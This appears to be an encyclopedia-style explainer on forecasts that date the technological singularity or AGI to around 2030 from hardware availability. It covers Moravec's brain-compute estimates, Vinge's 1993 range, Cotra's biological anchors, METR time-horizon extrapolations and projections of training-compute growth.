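# Dating the singularity to 2030 from hardware availability

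## What the argument says and where 2030 comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI better than humans drives technological progress too fast for people to predict or follow. Some forecasters date it by estimating how much computation a machine with human abilities would need and projecting the year in which computer hardware will supply that much. They expect the machine to exist in that year or soon after, and the singularity to follow shortly. Several of these forecasts give dates in or near 2030. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, produced the best-known early versions in 1988 and 1993. In the 2020s, researchers based the method on the computation used to train an AI model.

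Definitions of the singularity differ. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that nothing has to become infinite at that point, but the rules change and what follows is harder to foresee than the results of earlier technology. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis by ability: self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad's definition requires much more than Vinge's, since AI somewhat better than people might be enough to make the future that hard to foresee. A date for the singularity in Vinge's sense therefore need not be a date for it in Thorstad's.

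### Four claims

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, calls reasoning of this kind the "hardware argument". It breaks down into four claims:

1. A given architecture, meaning a software design held fixed for the estimate, needs an amount of computation R (the requirement) to reach a stated level of ability, usually that of a human.
2. The supply H(t), meaning the computation available at time t to whoever would build the system, reaches R in year X.
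3. The system exists within a short time of year X. That delay is the lag, L.
4. Superhuman AI follows soon after, and with it a singularity.

X is therefore the first year in which H(t) ≥ R, and the system arrives in year X + L.

Only claim 2 is directly about hardware, and it also involves money, because H(t) depends on what a builder can pay as well as on what a factory can make. Claim 1 is about software. It assumes that the design would reach the stated ability, which no study of chips can settle, and then gives a figure for the computation required. Claim 3 is about how quickly researchers find the right program once they have a machine fast enough to run it.

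Claim 4 rests on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Thorstad objects that the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis lack support.

Published versions of the argument allow more time for software than a 2030 date does. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes one version to Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In that version, cheap processing power will exceed that of the human brain within several decades, the software will probably follow within two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary puts cheap human-level processors at, say, 2040, human-level AI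 within another thirty years, and an intelligence explosion by 2070.

Those lags are upper limits, but they show how strong claim 3 must be to support a 2030 date. With a thirty-year lag, sufficient hardware would have had to be cheap by 2000, and with a twenty-year lag, by 2010. A forecaster who expects sufficient hardware only in the 2020s, and AI by 2030, is assuming a lag of a few years at most. Sandberg finds the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and the step to an explosion moderately plausible, and reports that most criticism targets claim 3, the step from cheap hardware to working AI.

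### A program that needs only a faster computer

Moravec (1998) reported in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that vision programs could already do tasks such as finding one part in a bin of jumbled parts for a robot, but needed about an hour on a computer running at 10 MIPS (million instructions per second). He estimated that the task requires 10,000 MIPS. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine executes in 3.6 seconds.

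Here the existing program is the given architecture, R is 10,000 MIPS, and H(t) is the speed of whatever computer the robot's owner can afford. If that speed starts at 10 MIPS, it must grow a thousandfold to reach R, which takes about ten doublings. Moravec put the doubling time of computer performance at eighteen months in the 1980s and twelve months in the late 1990s, so X is ten to fifteen years away. The lag is the time it takes to copy the program onto the new machine.

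That forecast is safe because somebody had already written the program and timed it. Forecasters of human-level AI in 1998 had no program to time, so they had to infer R from something else, as Moravec did from the size of the brain, and the lag had to cover all the work of inventing the program. "The hardware could run it" means that if somebody had the right program in year X, a computer could run it at a useful speed, while "someone has built it" also requires that somebody has the program.

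Early AI researchers disagreed about whether hardware or theory was holding the field back. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked theory. McCarthy joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". On his view, H(t) had already passed R and the timing depended entirely on L. Moravec, who was working on robot vision, thought the computers were too weak. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he says his computer took hours to match the views from two cameras, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. He concluded that humanlike performance needed computers a million times more powerful.

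Moravec argues that the lag will be short because software tends to appear when the hardware allows it. The arrival of intelligent machines, he writes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), is "paced by the growth of computing power". One of his examples is software that reads printed text. Good programs appeared at the end of the 1980s, as common computers reached 10 MIPS, and used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Such examples support his case, but they come from narrow tasks and don't show whether a mind would follow the same pattern.

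Moravec's dates from 1998 seem to leave some room for a lag between the hardware and humanlike competence. The paper puts the required hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. The preface to the book projects humanlike competence in thousand-dollar computers in forty years, or about 2038, after four generations of robots with roughly the minds of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. The gap is between nine and eighteen years. Moravec does not call it a lag, and in 2004 he gave the book's hardware date as about 2030, so the exact figure is uncertain.

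The phrase "to whoever would build the system" in claim 2 also affects X. Moravec estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He still did not date human-level AI to 2008, because he thought nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people are plentiful and cheap. He thought AI would have to wait until a sufficient computer cost about $1,000. With R held fixed, that choice of buyer moves X by more than a decade.

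### Vinge's forecast of 1993

Vinge presented his forecast in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close coupling of people with computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depend in large part on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. He wrote that, "based largely on this trend", he expected greater-than-human intelligence within the next thirty years. The forecast therefore covered more than AI, since a person working through a sufficiently intimate computer interface would also have counted.

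The year 2030 comes from Vinge's response to Charles Platt, who had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can be pushed back indefinitely, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

That makes 2030 the latest date that would not surprise Vinge. He did not name a most likely year, but the thirty years in his text end in 2023, and the middle of his range is 2017 or 2018. Anyone who cites him for a singularity in 2030 is mistaking the end of his range for his best guess.

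Vinge also shows no calculation for the range. He cites Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* for the hardware curve, and reports that participants in a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation disagreed about how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Most of them agreed with Moravec that hardware was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case the shortfall might be as much as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if this was right, a singularity might never come.

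The majority's view, counted from 1992, puts hardware that matches the brain between 2002 and 2032. This is close to Vinge's own range, and its late end falls after 2030 even with no time allowed for writing software. Vinge expected the software to take time because devising it would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation". He therefore thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He treated sufficient hardware as close to a precondition, so his 2030 bound holds only if hardware comfortably surpasses the brain before then.

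In notes from 2003, included in a later version of the essay titled *Technological Singularity*, Vinge calls the range of dates still reasonable but is more explicit about the weak point. He considers the strongest argument against a singularity to be that people may build the raw hardware but never manage to organise it into anything superhuman. He half-jokingly proposes a law for such a world, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, a computer ten times faster adds one fixed step of effectiveness, and a computer a million times faster adds only six.

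Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, describes a scenario in which ever larger software projects fail, so demand for faster chips falls and manufacturers slow their schedules. Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) then stops, even though physics would have allowed it to continue. In this scenario the supply of hardware depends on software, so claims 2 and 3 fail together.

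In his 2005 talk, Vinge warned the audience not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and advised them to work with several scenarios. Still, in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by his range of 2005 to 2030 and wrote that computing seemed on track with "the hardware side" of Moravec's picture.

### Three different dates, all called 2030

Vinge treated 2030 as an outer bound and would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence first appeared after that year. Moravec, by his own later account, estimated in 1988 that a $10,000 computer would match the processing power of the brain in "about 2020 or 2030". The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox reran Tom Davidson's model of training compute with newer figures from the research institute Epoch and got AGI in 2030.

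AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, though authors define it differently. Vinge's date covers all four claims, or at least everything up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Moravec's covers the first two, because it is the year when a cheap computer becomes fast enough. The 2020s models cover the first three by allowing almost no lag. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the method, from Moravec to Davidson, as estimating the computation that AGI needs and then predicting that AGI "will happen when we have that much compute", which makes L zero unless the modeller adds a lag.

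The newer models also estimate a different quantity. Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to run a humanlike program, while the newer models estimate the total computation needed to produce one by training. That total is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Moravec's 1998 figure for matching the brain was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, a computer of that speed would need about thirty years to train GPT-3. A machine fast enough to run a mind may therefore be far too slow to train one, and two forecasts can both give 2030 while assuming the hardware has to do different things.

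Readers of these forecasts confuse dates for hardware with dates for AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. But his book *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer with enough power for a humanlike machine would exist before 2010.

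## Estimating the computation a software design needs

For a program that already exists, R is the number of operations in each step multiplied by the number of steps per second. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec reports that chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it. Deep Blue's own general-purpose part could do only 1,000 MIPS, because chips designed for chess did most of the computing. R therefore depends on the kind of machine as well as on the program. Moravec thinks a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task.

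The computation used by neural networks, the programs behind today's AI models, is also easy to count. A network stores what it has learned in parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and makes one pass through its parameters for each token. Cotra (2020) notes in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, that a simple network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in each pass. Running a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token.

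Training takes more computation than the forward pass alone because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The approximations give:

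- running: 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token
- training: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

These rules need adjusting for some designs. Cotra puts typical networks at between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N should include only the parameters in use. Computation per task also grows with the number of tokens, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers needs far more than a model of the same size that replies immediately.

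### Running, training and experimenting

People read about four words a second. If a word counts as one token, GPT-3 needs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to process text at that speed. To train it in thirty days, a computer must sustain about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, nearly 90,000 times as much. An organisation that has the hardware to train GPT-3 this quickly can therefore run tens of thousands of copies at reading speed afterwards.

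In 1998, Moravec expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the computers inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot. His estimate for matching the brain, around 10^14 instructions per second, is for the computer inside the robot. By his ratio, the factory would need a machine of around 10^17 instructions per second.

Researchers also need computation to find a design worth training. They try out ideas on smaller models, compare the results and discard most of them, and the computation used for the final training run doesn't include this work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats the computation for experiments as a separate input to software progress, alongside researchers' labour. The previous model included only labour, and adding experiments moved the forecast about a year later. In the newer model, AI that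 writes code very quickly still has to wait for experiments to run.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In 1998 there was no humanlike program whose operations Moravec could count, so he started with a part of the nervous system whose job a program could already do, and scaled up. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs performed similar operations.

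The optic nerve carries about a million fibres out of the retina. Each one signals differences in light across a small patch of the image, or changes over time, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second in this way. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

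The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The retina figure comes from programs that people had written and timed. The factor of 100,000 assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, which nobody had measured. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec acknowledges that most of the brain "remains mysterious", but says that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

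*The Universal Robot* gives Moravec's 1988 estimate, which put the retina at a billion computations per second, as in 1998, but the brain at only ten trillion (10^13). The multiplier was therefore 10,000 in 1988 and 100,000 in 1998. Moravec later explained that he had switched from comparing numbers of neurons to comparing volumes, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With the neuron counts in his 1998 paper (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), the old method would have given a multiplier of only 1,000 and a requirement of 10^12 computations per second. Choosing volume over neuron count therefore raises R a hundredfold.

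One of Moravec's two checks on the result used chess. Deep Blue, at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to the brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. This was consistent with his estimate if Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the chess results could not rule out a much lower one. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10^16 operations per second, for example, Kasparov's efficiency would be about one part in 3,000.

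Moravec's other check used memory. He assigned one byte to each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100 million megabytes in total. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, which again gives 100 million MIPS. This is weak support, because one byte per synapse was a rough assumption and Moravec lists machines that depart widely from the ratio.

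The 10^14 figure assumes a program that nobody has written, which would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together as efficiently as good vision code reproduces the retina. Moravec says his figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. Researchers could test the estimate by writing a program that does the job of another well-understood brain region. The estimate would be too low if that program needed many more instructions per cubic centimetre than the retina programs, and too high if it needed many fewer.

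### How much of the brain to copy

Other estimates start from the brain's parts. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His later book *The Singularity Is Near* uses 10^16, which Grace (2015) treats as roughly 10^16 FLOP/s. The later figure is a hundred times Moravec's, mainly because Kurzweil counted calculations for every connection, while Moravec assumed that a program could take shortcuts across a whole group of neurons.

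AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* instead estimates the brain's computation from its communication. It compares an estimate of how fast signals travel between neurons with how fast computers move data around a network. If brains have the same ratio of calculation to communication as computers, the brain performs between about 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratios are similar.

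Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided choosing a single figure in 2008. They asked how much computation it would take to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings as well as its behaviour. The answer depends on the level of detail. Grace reports their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

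- 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, which tracks when each neuron fires and the state of its connections
- 10^22 FLOP/s for electrophysiology, which also tracks voltages and electric currents inside each neuron
- 10^25 FLOP/s for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemicals

For the middle level, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments. They allowed about 1,000 operations to update each compartment and 10,000 updates a second, which gives 10^22 operations a second. At the chemical level, each of the brain's 100 billion neurons needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what Moravec allowed for the whole brain. Their estimates across all levels range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one of individual molecules.

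Grace calculated that, at 2015 hardware prices, running a human brain would have cost about $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate and about $1 trillion an hour on the highest of the three emulation estimates. Both estimates could be correct, because they are for different programs.

An emulation is the easiest of these architectures to specify because it copies a working brain. Researchers could also learn which level of detail is sufficient by emulating a small animal. If a spiking-neuron model built from the animal's real wiring behaved and learned as the animal does, more detailed levels would be unnecessary for that animal and probably for people. If the model failed despite accurate data, the requirement would be higher than for a spiking-neuron model.

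But that test also needs brain data, because a computer of 10^18 FLOP/s could not emulate a person without a map of a human brain to run. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write that brain emulation requires recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and building the emulation with a body to control. They report substantial progress on all three since 2008.

Estimates of the brain's computing power don't establish how much computation a particular program needs. For example, Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS but estimated that a person doing calculations by hand works at less than a millionth of a MIPS. A computer can therefore match human arithmetic with less than one hundred-trillionth of the computation he attributed to the brain.

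The error can also go the other way. Cotra compares the experience AI programs train on with what a person gets in a lifetime. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. A program may need much more experience than a brain to learn a skill, and then much less computation to use it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to brain-based estimates because machines and brains use computation so differently. Defenders of these estimates can reply that the brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so its computation is still evidence about how much might be enough.

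### From running a brain to training one

Cotra used the brain's speed only as a starting point. Her draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate assumes 2020-level software and gives researchers two to five years to design a suitable model.

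She put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. She then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16, as a rough allowance for designs worse than the brain's. From this speed she worked out a size. If the model had the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Her formula for the total is:

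training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation for each second of the model's experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, where K and α are constants estimated from earlier networks. Cotra takes α to be about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in each example. H can be as short as one token for predicting text, because each guess can be checked immediately, but it might be months for learning a complicated new skill.

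This formula magnifies errors in the brain estimate. A faster model is also larger and needs more training examples, so if F is ten times too low, the training total is about sixty times too low. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude.

The horizon matters even more. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. If each example takes a year at 10^16 FLOP per second, it requires about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as training GPT-3.

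In one of her models, a fraction q of the training examples teach the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder teach skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knew the value of q for transformative AI, and the effective horizon depends heavily on it. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from about 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

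Cotra therefore calculated the requirement in six ways, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

| Anchor | What sets the figure | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27, adjusted to 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network with examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
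| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network with examples of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The medians span about thirteen orders of magnitude, and the spread of estimates within each anchor widens the range further.

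The lifetime anchor starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because AI models need far more experience than people do and human technology tends to be much less efficient than its natural counterparts. She called the size of the adjustment "somewhat arbitrary".

To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, she assumed an average of 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. She thought researchers could probably find a design with less computation, since evolution was under no pressure to limit how much it used, but she left the figure unadjusted because she might have underestimated other parts of it.

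The anchors make different assumptions about architecture. The three horizon anchors assume an enlarged version of the networks of 2020. The genome anchor assumes a compact design in which fewer than a billion parameters control a system the size of a brain. The lifetime and evolution anchors specify no architecture. The lifetime anchor assumes only that learning as a whole will be about as efficient as a human childhood, after the thousandfold allowance, and the evolution anchor assumes only that it will be about as efficient as natural selection.

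Cotra tested two of these assumptions. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's. If the genome anchor were right, training a mouse-sized model to learn new games quickly would take about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which she priced at $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way without success, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

She also reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, since AlphaStar's training had used that much. She ruled out anything lower and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

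A later training run that reaches an anchor's figure without producing transformative AI also counts against that anchor. But Cotra's figures assume the software of 2020, so a run with better software counts as more FLOP than it physically used. A model that did transformative work with far fewer than 3 × 10^14 parameters would also count against her horizon anchors, by showing that they overstate the size required.

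A range this wide can't identify a year. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard but defends the method as a way to bound timelines in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra's report supports this reading. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon figure or less would be enough, and 90% likely for the evolution figure. These estimates of how much computation would probably suffice can hold even if nobody builds the system in the way any of the anchors describes. Her forecast also depended on how quickly effective compute would grow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated this growth, but that mistake doesn't affect the anchors themselves.

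### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

Tom Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch, kept Cotra's brain-based method of setting the training requirement. A group of forecasters abandoned it in the AI Futures Model, published in December 2025. They think the method has a surprisingly good track record, but argue that tests of AI systems now provide better evidence.

The tests come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks each AI system completes. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A system with an 80% horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour.

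The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons as a function of effective compute, which includes improvements in software. They then judge what horizon an AI would need to replace all the programmers at an AI company, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. R is the effective compute at which the trend reaches that horizon. The milestone's definition also requires that the company use at most 5% of its computation to run the AI programmers.

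The given architecture here is whatever AI companies are building, plus the improvements that would continue the trend. The forecasters don't have to decide how detailed a model of a neuron must be or how efficient evolution was, but they still have to choose what horizon counts as success, which no measurement determines. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years.

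A hundred years is 1,200 months, so the longer threshold is about ten doublings beyond the shorter one. The choice between them would change R by a factor of 1,200 if each doubling of the horizon took twice the effective compute, and by more than a million if each took four times as much. Both factors are much smaller than the spread of Cotra's anchors, but they come from a single judgement.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. On an exponential trend, every doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. The forecasters prefer a curve on which later doublings take smaller increases. They reason that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Kokotajlo found that switching to an exponential while keeping his other settings delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated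 Coder by five years.

He also points out faults in the measurements. The people who set the times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set them for shorter ones. The way METR fits its curve can also give a system a shorter horizon when it improves on some tasks. Long tasks are expensive to create and time, so he worried that METR would more or less give up on measuring horizons by 2027.

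The estimate would be too low if companies still needed human programmers after AI systems reached the chosen horizon, perhaps because real projects demand things that the test tasks leave out, and too high if systems replaced the programmers before reaching it. The Automated Coder is only a milestone for programming, and the forecasters describe their conversion from AI-research skills to general abilities as "very rough", so their figure for R applies less directly to AGI than to software work.

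Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much faster programmers work with AI help, because that measures the effect on real projects. He suggests a careful study every six months, but when he wrote, researchers had not collected enough data to show a trend.

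## Projecting how much hardware will be available by 2030

After settling on R, a forecaster must decide which hardware counts as the supply, H(t). It could be the speed of a $1,000 computer, the speed of the largest single machine, the computation used in the largest training run, or the combined speed of all the hardware in the world. These quantities grow at different rates, so forecasters who agree about R can disagree by decades about when hardware will reach it.

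### How much the builder can spend

The date at which enough hardware becomes available depends heavily on the budget. By Moravec's price trend, $10 million would buy a supercomputer that met his 1988 requirement of 10^13 operations per second before 2010, but $1,000 would not buy that speed until about 2030. Moravec had found in 1974 that the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade, and at that pace a ten-thousandfold fall takes twenty years.

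The supercomputer came early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. This met Moravec's 1988 requirement, but he noted that robotics researchers, the people he expected to build the robot, could not use supercomputers of that class.

Moravec had changed his assumed buyer before. In 1974 he imagined an Apollo-scale project that would spend a few billion dollars connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers within about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project, and instead expected a supercomputer to reach humanlike performance in about twenty years. The 1988 book, as he later put it, "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. His date had moved from the mid-1980s to the late 2020s, largely because the assumed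 budget had shrunk from billions of dollars to thousands.

Grace thinks $1,000 is far too low a threshold. A $1,000 machine working forty hours a week for three years would cost about 16 cents an hour. A computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and lasts three years should be worth around $1 million, so somebody would build it at that price. Raising the threshold to $1 million brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

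Even for a fixed budget, the projected date depends on the kind of computer. Grace reports that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy the 10^18 FLOP/s they thought a spiking-neuron emulation needs. They got 2042 by extrapolating the price of ordinary computers and 2019 by extrapolating the price of supercomputers.

Current chips give a rough check on these forecasts. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, cost about $30,000 and performed about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). A million dollars therefore bought about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of what Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer trend predicted for 2019. Moravec's 1998 forecast was closer. He expected his requirement of 10^14 instructions per second to cost $1,000 at some point in the 2020s, and it cost about $3,000 in H100s, if one instruction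 counts as one operation. This comparison makes his forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was, because an H100 reaches its full speed only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use.

### All the hardware in the world

Ray Kurzweil counted everybody's hardware together. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind his date of 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
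2. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computation. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new hardware will perform at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26, which corresponds to ten billion people at 10^16 each.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

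Kurzweil places the singularity at the last step because he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts sees no clear reason to set the threshold at a billionfold advantage rather than at equality, though the billionfold advantage might serve as an upper bound. With equality as the threshold, the same figures give a date more than ten years earlier.

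AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares brains with the hardware made in a year rather than all the hardware in existence. It calls the difference minor, which is true while production is growing quickly. If output triples every year, all the hardware ever made adds up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ..., or 1.5 times the latest year's output, so correcting the error moves the date by less than five months. The difference grows when production growth slows. If output is constant and chips last five years, the hardware in existence is five times a year's output.

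The price assumption is a bigger problem. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in about thirteen years requires price-performance to double every five months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that it has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. At that rate, a billionfold improvement takes 51 years. Kurzweil's early-2030s figure of 10^17 also looks too high. In 2024, $1,000 spent on H100s bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and eight years of improvement at the same rate would raise that to less than a hundredth of his figure.

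However, Kurzweil underestimated spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expects investment in AI chips and data centres alone to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. It estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's total for human brains is 5,000 times as large. If the stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, it would match that total in late 2033. This is close to his schedule because spending would make up for much of the shortfall in price-performance.

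No single builder controls that total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. For a forecast based on training compute, the supply is the most computation that one organisation can put into one training run.

### What makes training runs grow

The computation in a training run is the product of the chips' peak speed per dollar, the dollars spent on them, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed that the program achieves. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 40% of the peak.

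The first three factors account for most of the growth:

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| Spending | 2.5 times | 240 times |
| Length of run | 1.2 times | 3 times |

Genewein and colleagues give the first two rates, and Epoch AI's 2024 study gives the third. Their product is growth by a factor of 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues put the measured growth of the largest runs at a factor of about 4 a year over the last decade. Epoch AI now gives a factor of 4 to 5 a year for language models, but warns that it has little data on the leading companies' runs after early 2025.

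A forecast of training hardware in 2030 is therefore mostly a forecast of spending. Moravec held the budget fixed, so his projected supply grew only as fast as price-performance, which takes nearly six years to improve tenfold at a rate of 1.5 times a year. The compute used in the largest training run has been growing tenfold every twenty months. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips improves by about 30% a year. That rate would reduce the six-year gain from price-performance from a factor of 11 to about 5, and spending would still contribute far more.

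Training time can't keep growing for much longer. Epoch AI thinks companies are unlikely to train one model for more than a year, because they would miss improvements in training methods that arrived in the meantime. Going from 72 days to a full year would give a one-time fivefold increase in compute.

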